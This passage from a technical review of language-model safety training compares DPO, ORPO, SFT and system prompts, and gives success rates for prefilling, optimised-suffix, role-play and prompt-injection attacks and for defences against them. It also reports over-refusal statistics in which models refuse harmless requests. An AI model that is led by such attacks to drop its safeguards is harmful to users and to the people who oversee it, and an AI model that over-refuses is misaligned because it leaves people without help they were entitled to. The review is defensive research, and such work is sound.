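where $h(x)$ is now the final activation vector and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the output vectors of the two tokens. Widening the gap means moving $h(x)$ along $e_a-e_b$. If thousands of triples contrast the same refusal opening with the same compliant opening, they all push the final activations the same way. But other token pairs give other directions, and *MetaSteer* points out that the identity alone doesn't guarantee a common one.

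### Shallow alignment

In the worked example of the DPO loss, the log-probability of the compliant answer fell by 20. The loss would be the same whether that fall was spread across the answer's tokens or came entirely from the first token, with every later token as likely as before once the answer had begun.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real chat models come close to this pattern. They named it shallow alignment: safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. To measure it, they took 330 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmful answer. They then gave the same instruction and the same beginning of the answer to a chat model and to its base model, and compared the two predictions for the next token:

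$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

They repeated this at every position $k$. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Refusals also depended on the opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training therefore only had to make the models begin with a refusal, since they could already continue one.

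The usual training data does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People don't normally write answers that begin by complying and then refuse. Ordinary preference triples lack such examples too, because the preferred response refuses from its first token.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 triples of a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal. DPO uses the same ingredients, but they trained with SFT. In half of the cases, the model saw only the prompt and had to produce the refusal. In the other half, it also saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful response and had to refuse from there. Because the harmful response was part of the input, the loss didn't directly lower its probability. To protect general ability, they mixed in harmless instructions with answers the model had generated before this training.

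The extra training raised the divergence from the base model at later positions and lowered the ASR for three kinds of attack:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (the answer starts with harmful text), 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench prompts | 65.6% | 19.0% |
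| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI prompts | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct prompts | 84.3% | 1.0% |

HEx-PHI is the collection of 330 instructions. The prefilling test closely resembles the new training examples, so the large improvement on it is the least surprising. Optimised suffixes are a better test of whether the remedy generalises, and they still succeeded almost one time in five. On general instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful data.

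A separate experiment addressed that weakness with a loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that much of the model's safety depends on the opening tokens.

### Why the learning concentrates on early tokens

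Qi and colleagues measured finished chat models, not models trained only with DPO. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue from the gradients that SFT and DPO both train the early tokens more strongly. After the first few tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, a base model assigns much higher probabilities to the tokens that follow. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient is therefore 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95.

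Their proof assumes near-certainty at later positions and applies to the start of training. In the Llama models they measured, the probability of the exact next token levelled off at around 0.5, which still leaves a push of about 0.5. The argument explains why training favours early tokens, but it doesn't rule out learning at later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason why training favours early tokens: they are part of the context for every later prediction, so the computations that handle them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

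Different training examples can move the effect to different tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before it decides whether to answer. After this training, the divergence from the unaligned model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and fades afterwards. The paper concludes that this removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. The measurement doesn't establish that, since the decision could become a new weak point.

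### Three training methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method changes how a model computes refusals. They trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a preference method that needs no reference model. They did not test DPO.

They measured ASR on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which range from direct requests to role play and encoded text. They used XSTest to measure over-refusal.

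| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
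| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR in every model and over-refused less than plain SFT, which is encouraging for training on preferred and rejected responses. But some of ORPO's advantage may come from differences in the training data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed response pairs and used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ORPO's safety generalised worst among the methods compared.

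In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning SFT. The effects of individual components varied more between models. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect under SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread it evenly. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects regardless of the training method.

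The paper's main claim is that none of the three methods combines refusal that is spread over many components, safety that can be strengthened without harming general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The second property seems to depend more on the base model than on the training method. When the researchers strengthened refusal inside the models, accuracy on general knowledge questions collapsed in Llama but stayed stable in Gemma under all three methods. Gemma trained with ORPO had spread-out refusal and stable accuracy but was not easy to correct, because an edit to a single attention head made over-refusal worse. The paper instead counts ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of the second property, although over-refusal is not the measure it defines for that property.

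The claim therefore describes only nine trained models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It also may not apply to DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reference model keeps DPO's changes small. If so, a method without one could change a model quite differently.

### Which prompts are likely to get past trained refusal?

The toy model of DPO updates suggested that trained refusal can miss a harmful request in a language absent from the training data. Jain and colleagues' simulations extend this failure to unfamiliar formats and to requests that combine a harmful task with a harmless one. The model can interpret such requests but represents them more like harmless ones.

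If alignment is shallow, anything that makes a compliant opening more likely should raise the attack success rate (ASR), even if the model represents the request as harmful. Optimised suffixes do this through the prompt. Prefilling and changed sampling settings do it without altering the prompt, so a test that varies only the wording of requests will miss their effects.

The results from Nguyen and colleagues partly fit this account. Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role play and similar reframing after plain SFT, while Qwen resisted those attacks better but remained vulnerable to encoded text. None of this predicts how often an attack will succeed. After ORPO, the three models' attack success rates ranged from 3.4% to 21.8% on the same WildJailbreak prompts, so the rate has to be measured for each model.

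## Does refusal in the weights withstand manipulation better than a system prompt?

Refusal trained into the weights has one certain advantage over a system prompt, which a developer can forget to send. It probably also withstands some kinds of manipulation better, but the best evidence for this comes from a related problem, in which attackers hide instructions in documents. None of the experiments below runs the same jailbreaks against two versions of one model, one trained to refuse with preference triples and the other told to refuse in a system prompt.

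### Two ways to widen the same gap

Other text in the model's input can weaken the effect of a system prompt. A long conversation can add thousands of tokens that steer the model toward different behavior, and the prompt has no effect if an application calls the model without it. The weights affect every prediction, and a user who can only type messages can't change them.

But a model with trained refusal doesn't refuse on every call. The weights only determine probabilities given a prompt, and a different prompt gives different probabilities. Both methods therefore act on the same quantity, the gap in log-probability between refusing and complying. A system prompt $s$ shifts the gap on a request $x$ by

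$$a(x)=\text{gap}(s,x)-\text{gap}(x)$$

and training shifts it by

$$b(x)=\text{gap}_{\text{trained}}(x)-\text{gap}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

For the two responses in a DPO triple, $b$ is the scaled margin divided by beta. If the model can only refuse or comply, its probability of refusing is $\sigma(\text{gap})$. Suppose that the gap starts at -2, that each method adds 4 on a plain request, and that a jailbreak halves both shifts. These numbers are invented:

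| Safeguard | Plain request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, system prompt missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| System prompt | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Training | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The example assumes the two methods are equally strong and equally fragile, so they differ only when the system prompt is missing. In a real model, one shift may shrink more than the other under a given attack, and the two may not simply add up. The shift from training depends on how closely the request resembles the training prompts and, where alignment is shallow, on the first few tokens of the answer. The shift from the system prompt depends on how consistently the model obeys system prompts, and it learned to obey them in training too. The choice is therefore between relying on a general trained tendency to follow the operator's instructions and relying on a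 specific one to decline harmful requests.

### How reliably models obey system prompts

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the general tendency. They collected system prompts from the GPT Store and HuggingChat, where people publish custom assistants. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, meaning rules whose violation a judge can check objectively. Many of these guardrails define the assistant's job, such as writing sales emails and declining other topics, so the results concern obedience to the operator more than safety.

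The RealGuardrails benchmark uses 14 system prompts that the researchers kept out of the training data. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or plainly conflicts with it, without technical tricks. Another 504 cases include 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of unrelated tasks as distractors. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels on 94% of a sample of 134.

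They also adapted three existing tests. System-RuLES sets rules that users try to make the model break, sometimes with adversarial tactics. TensorTrust uses attacks and defences from an online game in which players try to extract or bypass an access code. System-IFEval puts precise requirements for the answer into the system prompt. The table gives pass rates, so higher is better:

| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | System-RuLES | TensorTrust | System-IFEval |
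|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% | 56.6% | 56.4% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama with further SFT | 50.6% | 29.2% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama with DPO | 72.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 46.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama with SFT, then DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 78.5% | 83.8% |

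GPT-4o failed about a third of the handwritten cases, and Llama failed more than half. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But the differences between them support the view that how well a system prompt holds depends on how the model was trained. DeepSeek R1's published input format puts the system prompt in front of the conversation, with no marker to distinguish it. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama beat DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, on all five tests.

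Adding rules also weakened system prompts. In a separate test based on a text adventure game, Mu and colleagues varied the number of rules from 1 to 20. As the number increased, pass rates approached zero for every model they tested, even though no user message conflicted with the rules.

The distractor cases partly support the claim that system prompts lose influence in long conversations. Adding demonstrations made the test harder when they were separate turns, but not when they were all in one message. The separate turns showed the model doing other tasks, so they may distract it more than ordinary conversation of the same length would. Trained refusal can have this problem too, since DPO models have failed multi-turn safety tests.

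Mu and colleagues used about 30,000 triples for DPO training. They built 9,968 of these themselves, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred response and the worst of three answers from the weaker Mistral 7B as the rejected one. DPO alone raised Llama's pass rate by more than 20 points on both the handwritten and distractor cases, but lowered it by almost 9 points on TensorTrust. It also reduced compliance with prohibitions in the adversarial part of System-RuLES from 70.1% to 55.2%.

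SFT had nearly the opposite effect, with large gains on the two adversarial tests and a collapse on distractors. The training data is a likely reason, since the SFT mixture included 12,541 examples of attempted prompt injection and 20,000 harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers, while the DPO triples mostly contrasted obeying an instruction with ignoring it. DPO seems to have strengthened the distinction in its triples without making the model more resistant to attacks in general.

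Results were similar for four base models, which had only been pre-trained before this work. Adding DPO after SFT raised pass rates on distractors by 23 to 43 points, but its effect on TensorTrust ranged from a 9-point fall to a 10-point rise. Here preference training made the models obey system prompts more often, so it added to the effect of the prompts instead of replacing the prompts.

### Training against hidden instructions

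The closest test to a direct comparison concerns prompt injection, in which someone puts an instruction into data the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to resist this attack. The prompt in each triple contains a legitimate instruction and data with a second instruction hidden inside. The preferred response carries out the legitimate instruction, and the rejected response carries out the hidden one. Neither response is a refusal. The researchers could build the triples automatically by combining examples from an ordinary instruction dataset.

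They compared this training with five defences that only add text to the model's input. The test used 208 examples with a harmless hidden instruction, and the table gives the highest ASR among several handwritten attacks:

| Defence | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Warning that users may try to change the task | 38% | 78% |
| Reminder to ignore commands in the data | 35% | 79% |
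| Quotation marks around the data | 50% | 73% |
| Original instruction repeated after the data | 55% | 38% |
| One worked example of ignoring a hidden instruction | 0.5% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 0% |

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, adding a single worked example to the prompt did almost as well as training. Most other additions to the prompt helped little, and some made the attack more successful. The difference between training and prompting was larger against optimised attacks, which search automatically for effective text. The strongest of these succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign and more than 40% of the time against the worked example. This is good evidence that changing the weights can protect a model against this kind of attack when a prompt does not.

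*SecAlign* also tests what the rejected response contributes by comparing its method with StruQ, an earlier defence that uses SFT on the secure response alone. With the same underlying data, optimised attacks succeeded against StruQ 27% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 1% and 8% against SecAlign. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the insecure response to about -140, while SecAlign lowered it to about -300 without lowering that of the secure response.

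*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a drawback when it applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the model as an agent, which completes tasks by calling software tools. SecAlign always puts the hidden instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction often came from the user, so the model ignored it and returned nothing.

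The improved version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also uses the model's own answers as both the preferred and the rejected responses:

| Measure on the 70B model | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| ASR, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
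| ASR, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| ASR, optimised attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo means little, because an agent that completes only 6% of its tasks will rarely do what an attacker wants either. Meta-SecAlign is much more useful. It completed more tasks than the undefended model, though the gain was specific to this Llama model and remains unexplained. Task completion also depended on the source of the training responses, and was only 57.7% on AgentDojo when they came from GPT-5 instead of the model itself.

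Even so, the optimised attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign almost half the time, so a low ASR on fixed attacks is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attacker in this test could read the model's weights. Few real attackers of a hosted service can do that, but anyone can with an open-weight model. Meta-SecAlign's developers didn't compare it with defensive prompts, because they regard the two as complementary.

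These results may not carry over to refusal. When software follows the expected input format, it marks which text is untrusted data, so the model can learn to ignore any instructions in that text. A harmful request comes from the user, in the same place as legitimate instructions, so the model has to judge the request by its content. Both papers exclude jailbreaks. Tests of the Egida dataset on attack styles absent from training are more direct evidence about refusal.

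### A system prompt compared with safety training

One student's small experiment did test harmful requests. It compared two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little specific safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had much more. The student tried a short system prompt, a list of eight principles, about thirty lines of rules, every combination of these, and no system prompt. Each run included 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones from OR-Bench, plus 100 knowledge questions, and the student repeated each configuration three times with fresh samples.

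Every system prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmful requests, and suitable ones brought its refusal rate within 5% of RealSafe's. With a system prompt, the DeepSeek model refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe on the hard subset of OR-Bench, where RealSafe refused 98% to 100%, and between a fifth and a tenth as many on the general set. It refused more harmless requests with the shortest system prompt than with the longer ones.

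The student's experiment doesn't show that prompts beat preference training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, trained their models with SFT on 15,000 reasoning traces and mentioned DPO only as a possible extension. The two models in the experiment also come from different families, Qwen and Llama, and a limit on answer length cut off many of the DeepSeek model's answers. The experiment included no jailbreaks, so it didn't test resistance to manipulation. It does show that a prompt can work well on plain requests, so any claim about training needs a prompt baseline.

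Zhang and colleagues' own tests compare each model before and after safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter version:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score (0 to 1), plain requests | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness score, automatically rewritten requests | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Harmfulness score, requests that misrepresent their purpose | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts fully refused | 24.5% | 87.0% |
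| Safe XSTest prompts fully refused | 6.8% | 35.6% |

Training refusal into the weights clearly reduced the success of both attacks here, though automatic rewriting still worked fairly often. It also caused a large increase in over-refusal, although Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 88.8% of safe prompts, up from 8.4%. All 15,000 training prompts were harmful, so the data included no examples of prompts the models should answer.

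In the student's experiment, system prompts also had much less effect on RealSafe's over-refusal than on the DeepSeek model's. This is a drawback of robustness, because a trained tendency that is hard for users to override may also be hard for the operator to correct.

### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer can combine prompting and training through context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with one. Askell and colleagues described the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), their prompt contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved as they wanted. Sending that prompt with every request used computation and took up space in the model's limited input.

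The method needs two copies of the model. A frozen teacher receives the prompt $c$ and a request $x$, while the student receives only $x$. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid c,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the teacher opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the student does so 20% of the time, the divergence for that choice is about 1.15. It falls to zero when the student also reaches 90%. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) points out that the developer doesn't need to collect good answers separately, because the same model writes them.

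Context distillation trains a model to answer requests as it would with the prompt present, whereas ordinary training on the prompt's text would make the model more likely to produce similar text. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) used the method for task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and found that a developer could later overwrite old instructions with new ones.

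In the version above, the student learns from answers that the teacher is likely to give. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) changes this by having the student write the answers without the prompt. The teacher, which still sees the prompt, then supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training reduces the KL divergence in the opposite direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_l \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<l})\big]$$

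The student thus gets corrections on the kinds of answer it actually produces, including its mistakes.

Context distillation trains a model to refuse without the system prompt, but it doesn't make up for a weak prompt. The student learns to copy the prompted teacher, so if a jailbreak makes the teacher comply 40% of the time, a perfect copy also complies 40% of the time. DPO doesn't have this limit, because its loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred response more strongly over the rejected one. A developer can also improve on the teacher by filtering its answers. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with a larger teacher, instructing DeepSeek-R1 to refuse clearly harmful requests and then discarding every answer without an explicit refusal.

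Bilibili's Index model combined the two ideas, since the preferred responses in its DPO triples were refusals produced under a system prompt.

### Combining prompts and training

System prompts remain useful even in a model that refuses well without them. They take almost no effort to write, anyone on the team can read them, and the operator can correct a mistake within minutes. They can also include rules that suit only one product. For example, a sales assistant may need to decline requests for legal advice, but training that rule into a shared model would frustrate people who use the model for other purposes.

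The adventure-game test showed that longer lists of rules aren't always better. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 detailed safety policies while generating training data, the model's reasoning sometimes bypassed a strict rule by placing an unsafe request in a less restricted category. They instead chose clearly unacceptable requests and told the model to refuse apparent risks, an approach they describe as simpler but still effective.

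An operator with control over how the model runs can also strengthen a system prompt without any training. Classifier-free guidance computes each next token twice, with and without the system prompt $s$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log\pi_{\gamma}(y_l)=\log\pi(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})+\gamma\big[\log\pi(y_l\mid s,x,y_{<l})-\log\pi(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})\big]+\text{constant}$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a higher value gives the system prompt more weight. Mu and colleagues excluded tokens to which the model gave a low probability, to keep higher values from producing nonsense. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method raised the pass rate on distractors from 61.9% to 78.8% and on TensorTrust from 55.5% to 61.0%. They chose the best settings for each test, so an operator might see smaller gains. The second prediction also roughly doubles the computation. Guidance improved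 pass rates much less on the model they had already trained with SFT and DPO.

Changes to the weights can also be adjusted after training. Both SecAlign methods train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. *Meta-SecAlign* describes how an operator can scale the adapter's contribution up or down. In tests on the 70B model, a larger contribution lowered the average ASR but slightly reduced general ability. The same approach might let a developer reduce over-refusal without retraining, although these tests measured only prompt injection.

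### Damage from later fine-tuning

Changing a model's weights can weaken or remove its trained refusal. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples severely weakened safety, but people who fine-tune a model for mathematics or legal work can also weaken its safety without meaning to. Fine-tuning does not change the text of a system prompt.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of training method affects this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of training text, and then measured ASR under five jailbreaks, including role play, persona instructions and translation. The six training methods included SFT, DPO, ORPO and training with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Another was inoculation prompting,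 which adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

With up to 50,000 tokens, the choice of method made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). From about 200,000 tokens, ASR rose fastest under SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens on mathematics problems, the Llama model trained with ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the ASR was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5%, which is probably the better tradeoff for most developers.

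The differences between methods are much less clear when averaged across all training lengths. On mathematics, ASR was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for the KL penalty, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues list that penalty among the protective methods. On the other three subjects, all six methods averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on the longest training runs.

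The methods also weren't compared on equal terms, because DPO and ORPO trained on unsafe rejected responses, which plain SFT cannot use. The paper's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model, so if the code follows the formula, the result may not apply to standard DPO. ORPO doesn't always resist attacks better than DPO. In a *SecAlign* test on Llama-7B, an optimised attack succeeded 34% of the time after ORPO and 15% after DPO.

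*Objective Matters* doesn't compare trained refusal with a system prompt after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may weaken the prompt's effect too, because the model's tendency to obey the prompt is also in the weights and can change even though the text doesn't. Mu and colleagues applied SFT to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to improve that tendency, but it cut the pass rate on distractors from 61.9% to 29.2%. An operator who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test its refusals again, both with and without the system prompt.

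## How much protection do a few thousand triples buy, and how much over-refusal do they cause?

Training on a few thousand triples can make an existing chat model much harder to jailbreak, for a few dollars of computation. The effect on harmless requests is less predictable. Similar data leaves some models almost unchanged but makes others refuse far too many harmless requests. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran with the Egida dataset at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

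### Building the Egida triples

The team sorted Egida's 2,949 harmful requests by hand into 27 topics and put each request into 20 jailbreak styles. Together with the plain requests, this gave 61,830 prompts. The training set covered six broad topics, such as violent crime and cybercrime, and used 11 styles. The test set covered three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health) and used the other nine styles, including the two that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models.

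They built a separate set of triples for each model:

1. The model answered the training prompts, and the team kept the prompts that received an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response.
2. Two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, answered the plain version of each request under a system prompt that told them to be as harmless as possible.
3. Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled these answers as safe or unsafe. When both models gave a safe answer, the team used Mistral's, because Phi's were mostly one-line refusals.
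4. The safe answer became the preferred response for the plain request and for all its jailbreak versions.

This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 triples per model for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. The developers of these models had already trained them with SFT and DPO, so the experiment measures what extra triples add to a finished chat model.

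### How far the attack success rate fell

After training on all the available triples, the models' ASR fell by "10% to 30%". Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are. The most successful attack style still worked about 5% of the time after training, so if 30% were a relative reduction, it would have started at only about 7%. That seems too low, because the team describes the Egida test as harder than another benchmark on which every model was below 10% even before training.

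Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 triples, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The larger models were safer before training on the triples, but model family mattered more than size during training. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after only 1,000 triples. The researchers found no explanation in the developers' technical reports. Both families had been pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and had been through DPO.

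Variety in the training data mattered less than volume. The team trained models on one to six topics and one to 12 attack styles. More variety sometimes lowered the ASR, but not significantly. Results differed much more between attack styles than between topics, and models had different weaknesses, even within the same family. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack that fails on one Llama model will fail on another.

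These results are good evidence that refusal can transfer to unfamiliar topics and styles. But all the attacks in the test are fixed templates, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the trained model. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries if the tries were independent.

The longest training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at the cloud prices of the time. These figures exclude safety testing, which used about twice as much energy as training across the whole project, and the work of people who labeled topics and reviewed answers. The large models needed 64 GPUs at once because of their memory use.

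### How far to trust the judge

Llama-Guard-3-8B judged all these answers, but its 77.67% agreement with the human raters is less impressive than it sounds. Excluding "uncertain" labels, the raters called about 63% of the answers they checked safe, so a judge that labelled every answer safe would have agreed with them that often.

The raters also disagreed with each other. All three who saw an answer gave it the same label in 726 of 1,000 cases. The share of answers that a rater called unsafe ranged from 29% to 41%, partly because each rater saw a different selection. The raters were five of the paper's authors, too few to represent how people in general judge harm.

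The judge's errors matter less when comparing scores from before and after training, because the same judge scored both and a consistent bias partly cancels out. A fall of 10 to 30 points is probably real. But the judge, Llama Guard, also screened the preferred responses, so training may have taught the models to write answers that this particular judge rates as safe.

A more specific rubric can help. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), one author labeled 624 answers to jailbreak prompts. An older rubric matched 90.5% of these labels. The paper's own rubric, which counts an answer as harmful only if it gives usable assistance, matched 98.6%. The labels came from only one person, but the gap shows how much the definition of harm can change the result.

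### More triples or better ones?

Guan and colleagues also tested data volume over a much wider range. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 100 to 63,094 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, then on a filtered subset of up to 5,406 pairs with a clearer contrast between the responses. They measured ASR under refusal suppression, a jailbreak that discourages the model from declining. The original model's ASR was 34.9%.

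| Number of pairs | ASR, original data | ASR, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

A hundred pairs did almost nothing. Two thousand filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones, so selecting the data can greatly reduce the training needed. The larger datasets also involved more training steps, and the researchers ran each setting above 200 pairs only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Unlike most of the Egida models, this one kept improving well beyond 2,000 pairs, so 2,000 is a reasonable minimum to try, and more may add protection.

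More training on the same kind of data can help too. *QA-LIGN* (2025) used DPO on a version of Llama 3.1 without its original refusals. The model gave unsafe answers to 67.3% of 4,490 harmful prompts after 100 training steps and to 43.0% after 800. After 800 steps, it also refused 6.5% of harmless test prompts.

DPO achieved much less in other experiments. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) used pairs of safe and adversarial responses and lowered the ASR of Llama-3 8B only from 67.4% to 63.8%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved by a similar amount, from 65.1% to 61.7%. The paper attributes the small reductions to safe and unsafe answers remaining entangled in the model's internal representations. These figures are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

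Triples can also fall short when a model works with tools. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside software. It used 4,410 triples to teach models to refuse harmful tool requests that look harmless. Most models improved, but the strict refusal rate stayed poor in all of them. The majority-vote rate averaged 2.7 times the strict rate, which suggests that the models often refused a request on most attempts but not all. If an agent can delete files or send money, a single failure to refuse may be enough to cause serious harm.

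### Over-refusal depends on the model

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal on the general set of OR-Bench and its hard subset. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models trained on Egida. But the rate for Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four, rose sharply after 2,000 triples and passed 20% on both sets near 4,000.

They then trained two models on larger datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, made by adding material from three other collections to Egida. At 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the general set and 70% of the hard subset. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even at 100,000, although it lost about 10% of its score on general ability tests. The added material was unlabelled and differed from Egida, so the jump in Llama's refusals may come partly from the content of the new data and not only from its volume.

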